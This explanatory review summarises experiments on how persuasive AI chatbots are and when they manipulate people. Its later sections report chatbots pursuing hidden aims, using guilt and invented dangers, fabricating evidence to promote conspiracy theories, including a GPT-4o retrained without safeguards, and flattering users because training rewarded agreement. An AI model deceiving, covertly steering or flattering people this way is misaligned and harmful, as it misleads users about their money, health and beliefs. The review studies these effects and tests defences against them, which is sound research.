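Almost half of the participants in the newer meta-analysis came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Chen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models and found that the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees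 by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video.

The models also led on the minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because the video failed to play. The researchers instead took the advertising figure from their earlier paper and adjusted it for differences between the participants. These figures measure how many people support a policy, not how far they agree on a scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10-point effects in the *Levers* experiments.

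In a second experiment, from November 2025, chatbots argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed opinions by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude also ranked highest and Grok lowest on most measures in the August experiment. The gaps between neighbouring models are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and newer models have since replaced all four. The ranking is useful mainly as a sign that developers' choices matter, because one model can change opinions about one and a half times as much as another of the same generation.

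### Weighing the facts or giving in to them

A chatbot that persuades with facts may leave listeners' autonomy intact, because they can check the facts and weigh them, but it is unclear whether people in these experiments did so.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without considering the arguments themselves. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters. A saver who changes her mind after hearing forty facts about the growth fund may have weighed them, or she may have trusted the chatbot because it knew so many.

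The second response makes some sense. Among humans, someone who can produce a great deal of evidence has usually done some work, and the evidence has to come from somewhere. But this rule of thumb relies on facts taking effort to collect and recite, and a chatbot can produce them with almost no effort for either side of nearly any question.

Participants in the contest were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims made people feel they had learned something just as often as true ones did. This is understandable, since few people could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. But relying on reasons that nobody has time to examine is not much better for self-government than relying on reasons that nobody can examine.

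People may also put up less resistance because they know they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino and a co-author asked people to discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result.

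The reason seems to be that people see no point in trying to change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, many described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones. But arguing back is also one way for people to test whether a claim holds up against an objection, so those who don't bother lose a check on their own beliefs. This happens without the chatbot deceiving them, and an honest notice that they are talking to an AI could make the effect stronger.

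This gives reason to doubt that disclosure will protect people. It also doesn't fit easily into the usual definitions of manipulation, since nothing is hidden and the tendency is the listener's own. A company that knew about the tendency and chose a chatbot over human staff to exploit it would be easier to accuse of manipulation.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a chatbot conversation on people's opinions disappears, but some of it remains. Psychologists have generally found that opinions formed without much thought are less durable, so one would expect people to return to their earlier views fairly soon if they had merely been swayed by the number of claims.

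In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In Lin's American experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their contest again, and 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

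The 1.9-point effect that remained after ten months makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for so long. The share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the humans, so there is no sign that the AI's long, fast messages changed minds in an unusually shallow way. But the remaining effects are small and the estimates imprecise, so their persistence is weak evidence that people had thought hard.

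A temporary change of opinion can have permanent results if the person makes a decision before it fades. A voter whose opinion shifts for a month cannot take back a vote she casts during that month. Likewise, the saver could lock her money into the growth fund and later lose her enthusiasm for it.

### From opinions to actions

Experiments on opinions assume that people who change their minds will eventually behave differently. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and electoral reform. Participants in Britain talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes and could then sign by entering their name and email address on a petition website. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed. The chatbots were told not to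 reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, so the persuasion was less open than in Lin's experiments.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than those who had a neutral conversation. They also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants, the increase in signing was 19.7 percentage points. This experiment used some newer models, different instructions and two new causes, so the larger increase doesn't show that chatbots became better at persuading people in the six months between the experiments.

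More surprisingly, changing opinions and prompting action didn't go together. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both correlations are consistent with no relationship.

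Fifteen points on a graph can't rule out a moderate correlation, and these figures compare versions of a conversation, not individual people, so some people may have signed because they had changed their mind. But other evidence suggests that the two effects have different causes. Versions in which participants felt they had learned more changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but learning had no such relationship with signing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

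Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on opinions came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who had. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But the result fits what campaigners have long known, that converting opponents and getting supporters to turn up are separate jobs.

Getting a supporter to sign may threaten her autonomy less than changing her views would, because she is acting on a belief she already had, but this depends on how the chatbot persuades her. Some strategies in the second experiment gave supporters information about what their signatures could achieve. Others encouraged them to imagine regretting it if they did nothing, or led them through small commitments that made refusal feel inconsistent. Philosophers who regard manipulation as a form of pressure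 could object to the strategies in this second group, even when the supporter cares about the cause.

In their last experiment comparing chatbots with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI raised more partly because it persuaded more people to give and partly because the gifts were larger.

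In this experiment, the AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so information can evidently prompt action when it is about the action itself. Nobody tested whether another approach would have raised more. The canvassers also worked entirely in text, so they could not benefit from a friendly face or voice. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

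### Paid attention and small stakes

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. In the contest with human experts, participants earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. They had joined an online research panel and agreed to discuss topics such as housing or immigration with a stranger, while most political campaigns fail to get people to engage at all. Outside a survey, people can close the chat window after one message or never open it.

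The number of people who have such a conversation could therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign's chatbot moved everyone who talked to it by 13 percentage points, but only one voter in a hundred did so, the average opinion in the electorate would move by 0.13 points. An advert that reached half the electorate and moved those people by half a point would have almost twice the effect. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in real elections hear many competing messages, whereas participants in these experiments heard only one side.

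The actions also required very little from participants. Signing a petition took a name and an email address, and the donation came out of a £1 bonus they had just received. Someone could reasonably give 20 pence to a good cause after a pleasant conversation without much thought. People may be more careful with a vote or their own savings. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test more demanding behaviour, such as vaccination or changes in diet, and an effect on petitions gives little guidance about how large the effect on such behaviour would be.

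The experiments do not necessarily exaggerate the influence of chatbots in ordinary life. They tested single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, while some people now talk to the same chatbot every day and have come to trust it. The saver, for example, opens her app by choice and already keeps her money there. If one conversation still has an effect of about 2 points after several months, weekly conversations might sustain or increase that effect, or she might get bored and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

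## What happens when a chatbot lies or hides its aim?

In most of the political experiments, participants could tell that the chatbot was arguing for one side. The experiments closest to manipulation gave the chatbot an aim hidden from participants or allowed it to make up evidence. People changed their choices in these experiments too, and some chose an option that was plainly worse for them. But adding manipulative tactics to a hidden aim made surprisingly little difference. Arguing for a false theory changed beliefs about as much as arguing against it.

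### Covert goals in three subjects and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues published the Google DeepMind experiments in March 2026. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they split money between the steady fund and the risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one of which worked better but had worse or less certain side effects.

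The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group talked to a model instructed to pursue a covert goal with particular manipulative tactics. The second group's model had the covert goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, and afterwards everyone gave their view again.

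Participants then received two offers. One asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or talking to a financial adviser. The other asked them to spend money by giving part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra £1 on the investment split they had just chosen, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The table shows percentages calculated from the participant counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who initially opposed what the model or the cards promoted.

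| | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had by far its largest effect in finance. The odds of changing sides were 3.05 times those in the card group when the model had only a covert goal, and 3.44 times when it also had the tactics. Some of this effect may come from learning, since a conversation lets people ask about technical details that a card leaves out. Participants staked the £1 on their own final split, whichever fund it favoured, so the money measure reflects how willing they were to act on their decision, not how far the model had moved it.

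In policy, more people changed sides and signed petitions after talking to the model, but the small difference in donations could easily be due to chance. In health, the model did better than the cards only when it had instructions to use the tactics. The health cards were a harder standard to beat. They were written as reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two subjects, so the result doesn't mean that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training kept it close to its script.

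Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. Participants in India were more likely to commit themselves or their money in policy and health, but fewer became more convinced of a view they already held. A developer that tests a model only on British and American volunteers would therefore learn little about how it affects people in India.

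Participants also rated the chatbot, which gives some idea of whether its aim stayed hidden. In finance, they rated how far they agreed that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5, with or without the tactics, even though the model had been instructed to promote one of the funds. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and his co-authors hold, this is fairly direct evidence of it.

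### Eight tactics that did not predict success

The team measured the model's behaviour by counting eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues: making people feel guilty, exaggerating or inventing dangers, blaming problems on an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception and memory, making false promises, pressuring the user to conform, and creating false urgency or scarcity. Appeals to fear count only when the danger is exaggerated or invented, which is consistent with Noggle's point that some fear is appropriate.

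A second language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, attacks on outside groups and appeals to guilt were the most common.

The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. The rates there were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% for a model that only had to help the participant decide. So, at least in simulation, a covert goal led to many more manipulative cues even without an instruction to use them.

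The first policy group had more than three times as many replies containing cues as the second, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In individual conversations, people whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position, while attacks on outside groups and doubts about the user's surroundings were associated with more change.

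One explanation is that the tactics could add little because both versions of the model already had a goal, a one-sided case and several rounds in which to answer objections. The political experiments suggest that a plain factual case can produce much of the persuasive effect. Another explanation is that the model may turn to fear and guilt when a participant resists, which would make them most common in conversations that were already going badly. Or people may dislike being made to feel guilty by a chatbot. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers randomised the model's overall instructions and not the separate tactics. They also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested.

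The counts are also uncertain. The automated judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases. They agreed with the judge only slightly more often than expected by chance, and with ordinary raters no more often than chance. Random errors in the counts tend to make any relationship between tactics and success harder to detect.

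The instruction to use tactics increased the share of people who changed sides on health. It also increased the share who became more convinced of what they already thought, on both health and finance. But the researchers counted cues only for policy, so it's unclear whether extra cues caused these increases.

These findings make it hard to test a model before release. A developer that counted only manipulative cues would conclude that the model with only a covert goal was much safer than the other, although it changed almost as many people's minds about policy. But measuring only changed minds would miss every failed attempt at manipulation. Akbulut's team recommend measuring both, because they consider the attempt a process harm even when it has no effect.

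### Bad advice about purchases and feelings

Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had already found something similar on a smaller scale. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario described an imaginary person's situation and offered four options, one that suited the person best and three that were harmful in different ways. The harmful purchases, for instance, were a product that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the person could afford, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription.

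Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Every chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's results from a short personality test. A neutral version had the goal of helping the participant. A manipulative version had the hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third version had the same hidden goal plus a list of established psychological strategies.

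The researchers looked at whether people ended up rating the promoted harmful option above the best one. For purchases, the odds of this were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high when the manipulative chatbot had the catalogue. For emotional problems, the odds were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the catalogue made the chatbot more effective overall.

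That agrees with the DeepMind policy results, but only weakly. Each of the six combinations of chatbot and subject had about 40 people, so the study could have detected only a large advantage for the catalogue. The participants were also judging for a fictional person. Someone deciding how to handle a quarrel with her own friend knows the friend and has more reason to get it right. Ratings became slightly worse even with the neutral chatbot, which suggests that a conversation with GPT-4o could lead people astray without any hidden goal. Sabour and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

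### When one fund is worse whatever happens

People reasonably differ over how much risk to take, so a saver who moves money into a riskier fund hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering a choice between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one provider left the investor with more money however the market moved, but it was not obvious which, because one charged less for each purchase and the other charged less at the end.

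Some investors chose a provider without advice, and others first consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. A line in the chatbot's instructions determined whether it promoted the better provider or the worse one, which could be an expensive mistake to choose. Promoting the better provider raised the share of investors who made the better choice by 23.6 percentage points. Promoting the worse one lowered that share by 29.3 points.

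The researchers also paid ordinary people a commission to act as advisers. These advisers steered investors too, but when the task was to promote the worse provider, a chatbot presented as the bank's own reduced good choices by 13.6 points more than they did. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it.

Corrupted information can have effects at least as large. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an assistant that drew its evidence from sources the researchers had tampered with and was instructed to slant how it presented that evidence. In an artificial task with known right answers, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents that decided on people's behalf fell by up to 28 points, so handing over the decision reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

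### How ethics rules limit the stakes

Researchers can't ethically cheat people out of their savings to study manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm would not be defensible, so they invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups in their study and kept the sums tiny. The worst investment outcome in Britain was a loss of 50 pence. All participants then watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition.

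These precautions may bias the results in opposite directions. As with the petitions and small donations, people might take more care when more is at stake. But the studies left out some of the people a manipulative chatbot could harm most, such as someone who is ill and frightened. The experiments show that hidden steering can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it would succeed when the decision matters.

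### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This raised the worry that such conversations might also increase belief in them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

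Participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, to exclude firm believers and firm sceptics. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. The study had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

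The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the chatbots were allowed to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
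|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accuracy required | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the chatbots could lie, the truth was not consistently more persuasive. Gemini was better at arguing against the theories, Claude was if anything better at arguing for them, and the differences for both versions of GPT-4o could be due to chance. Chatbots that lied more were not clearly more persuasive either. The share of claims that were false was more than twice as high for Gemini as for Claude, but Gemini had a smaller effect.

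Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguing for a theory seems to have persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost completely. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because the average starting belief of 55 left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

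People did not notice that they were getting worse information. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. They also found the chatbot arguing for the theory more cooperative, and thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. This is understandable because the chatbot arguing for the theory was agreeing with something they already half believed.

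Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. The fourth experiment asked them to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour from Claude, Gemini and Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may worry about looking foolish in front of others, even when their private belief has changed. For ethical reasons nobody published anything, so these are only intentions.

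### Corrections and accuracy requirements

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory was corrected before leaving. They read that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that was given the whole earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, the correction lowered their belief in the theory by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before they talked to either chatbot. The correction also reversed the effect in the second and fourth experiments.

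This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, included an admission that the first chatbot may have lied, and dealt with the exact claims the person had heard. Outside an experiment, few people have their chatbot conversations checked for them, and by the time they have doubts, they may have forgotten which claims convinced them. Costello and colleagues did not test corrections that arrived weeks later.

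In the third experiment, requiring the chatbot to use accurate arguments reduced the effect of promoting a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, but didn't significantly change the effect of arguing against one.

The requirement worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not really try to promote the theory. Sometimes it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory but was only 64% as effective as the standard version.

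Most of the remaining effect came from true statements. A chatbot can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context, and put two true claims together so that they imply a false one. Psychologists call this paltering. The savings app that gives forty accurate facts about a fund but omits its past losses is an example. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. Checking a chatbot's claims one at a time would therefore miss much of what misleads people.

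The requirement was hardly necessary for GPT-5.2 in the fourth experiment. It had the same instructions to promote the theory as the other models, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points and the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 20.8 percentage points.

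A developer can build a capable model that mostly resists this kind of instruction, but the ordinary safeguards on the other three models were not enough. A requirement written into a prompt is weaker protection, because whoever writes the prompt can leave it out. The company behind the savings app writes its chatbot's instructions and would have little reason to add a requirement that cost it commission.

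### Labels and disclosures

Labeling AI-written text, a common suggestion, probably won't make it much less persuasive. Participants in these experiments mostly had that information already. Costello's team did not hide that the other party was an AI, and their consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, yet people in the first two experiments still moved by about 12 to 14 points on average. An earlier experiment that they cite, from 2025, found that conversations with a language model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human, which also suggests that a label would make little difference. Labels may even backfire, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

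People who see such a label learn who wrote something but not the writer's aim. Greubel and colleagues tested a disclosure that seems more useful, telling some investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. These investors followed the chatbot's advice about as often as investors with a neutrally presented chatbot, even when the advice was bad. Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Francesco Salvi and others, in which disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on shoppers.

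Knowing about a conflict of interest may not help someone who can't judge the products for herself. An investor who distrusts the bank's chatbot still has to work out which fee structure is cheaper, and the chatbot's explanation is the only one she has. She could do the opposite of what it recommends, but the product the bank has an interest in selling may still be the better one.

### A warning about persuasion

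The evidence for a short lesson in how chatbots can be used is more promising. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. These findings suggest that some familiarity with what these systems do could protect people.

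Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a brief warning helps protect people against AI political persuasion. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 political questions.

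The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%, with a plausible range of about 37% to 60%. It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable further protection.

The warning halved the shift, but the shift was fairly small to begin with. People who had not read the warning moved by about 8 points on average, though this varied widely between issues. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by only about 2 points. In the second experiment, the general warning on its own narrowly missed statistical significance, and the evidence for the warning comes mainly from the pooled result.

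This warning may have worked where the bank's disclosure failed because most people already have some view about housing or family policy, which they can keep when they become suspicious of a chatbot. They have no such view about two unfamiliar fee structures. If that is the explanation, warnings will help least where people most need advice. Orchinik and Rand caution that the results may not carry over from political attitudes to factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

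A warning may also make people resist sound arguments. The accuracy requirement weakened the case for conspiracy theories and left the case against them almost intact, but a warning that chatbots can be one-sided may lead readers to discount both. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning makes people more discerning or only more stubborn. They also measured attitudes straight after a single conversation, whereas people who see the same warning every time they open an app may soon stop reading it.

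## Can a model steer people when nobody set out to manipulate them?

Developers can build a persuasive product without wanting to persuade anyone. A writing assistant may favour one side of an argument because of the text it was trained on, and a chatbot may flatter people because flattery earned good ratings. A companion app may send messages pleading with users to stay because the company tracks how long they stay. In most experiments on these effects, researchers build in the slant themselves because they need to know its direction. These experiments show how a slant affects people, but other evidence is needed to establish whether ordinary products have one.

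### Writing assistants that lean one way

Much of this research builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, now a very old model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

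Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Haste explains part of this, because the fastest writers were influenced most, but people who spent four to six minutes on their posts were influenced too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the suggestions thought they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

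To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers usually pause to search their memory for the next idea. Here a suggestion arrived during the pause, and people stopped to judge it. One participant said that thinking up a sentence took more effort than deciding whether to agree with one. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict them and then added examples from their own lives, so they ended up expressing the assistant's idea in their own voice. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% of the time, which suggests that reading suggestions used up much of the time they would have saved.

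Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had almost four times the odds of including that topic in their post, and 1.65 times the odds of discussing it in words they had typed themselves. Some of this must be because the writer's topic prompted the suggestion, since an assistant continues whatever the writer has begun. But writers were randomly assigned to an assistant, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

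The participants felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but Bhat and colleagues point out that participants could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. This lack of choice seems closer to a loss of autonomy than the modest change in opinion suggests, because it affects what people consider before they weigh anything. However, a newspaper or a talkative friend also affects what people consider, and few would say that either takes away their autonomy.

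*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. An assistant that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the content of the arguments can't fully explain the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, though these people selected themselves and may differ from the rest.

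In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views later moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

Orchinik and Rand's warning worked better, roughly halving the effect of a chatbot that argued with people about politics. Perhaps a warning helps people resist someone else's argument but comes too late for sentences they have written themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may infer their opinion from what they wrote, adjust it to match, or have the one-sided points fresher in mind. The experiments could not separate these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

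### Whether ordinary models lean

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for social media posts based on them that preserved the original voice and meaning. Automated classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

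The edits tended to move supporters' and opponents' posts in the same direction. If the classifier had only been scoring polished prose as more emphatic, the two groups should have moved further apart. The opinions models gave when asked correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive view but tended to edit posts against it, so a developer who only asked a model for its opinions would miss some of the bias.

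A small bias in an AI's edits could also build up as people read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by making each person's opinion a weighted average of her original view and the views in her neighbours' posts, all of which the AI has edited. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives her original view a weight of 20%, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way from its author's opinion towards 1. The first edited posts will express an opinion of 0.55, a shift of 0.05. If *x* is the opinion at which everyone settles, then *x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1), which gives about 0.64. The final shift is 0.14, nearly three times the first, because the AI moves each new round of posts towards 1.

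My figures come from a model of opinions, with no human participants. They would be different for people who are more stubborn or who seldom use the AI.

 Simulations on data from real social networks, some of them with only part of the population using the AI, also amplified the bias.

A platform's design choices can also tilt a model's output toward one side. The same researchers reproduced the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to people's posts. Grok's context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's published instructions, whose author may have intended something quite different.

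A model can distort what people write without favouring either side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Models also changed the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar. Heavy users were more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice. That complaint matters because autonomy includes recognising one's views as one's own, though a writer who notices the problem can still discard the draft.

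Expertise may not offer much protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The final recommendation the agent favoured had no clear effect of its own, but the options it favoured in the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the specialists' recommendations.

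Following a capable assistant on a close call can be sensible, and this agent made an honest case, but the specialists do not seem to have seen themselves as relying on it. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 77% repeated its talking points when justifying their choices, while only 15% mentioned it. People normally justify a decision by giving reasons, wherever they heard them, but a reader of the analysis would still think that an expert had made those choices independently.

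### How approval rewards agreement

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings. People, or models standing in for them, choose the replies they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, training will reward agreement, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy.

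*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or harm. The human replies came largely from Reddit and advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic interaction made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

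An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified in some conversations and as unjustified in others. People who talked to the approving model were more convinced that they were right and less inclined to make amends. They also trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

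The comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone, so part of the gap may come from people who felt scolded into apologising. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict influences how people see their own quarrels, but it doesn't measure how far flattery moved them from the view they would have reached on their own.

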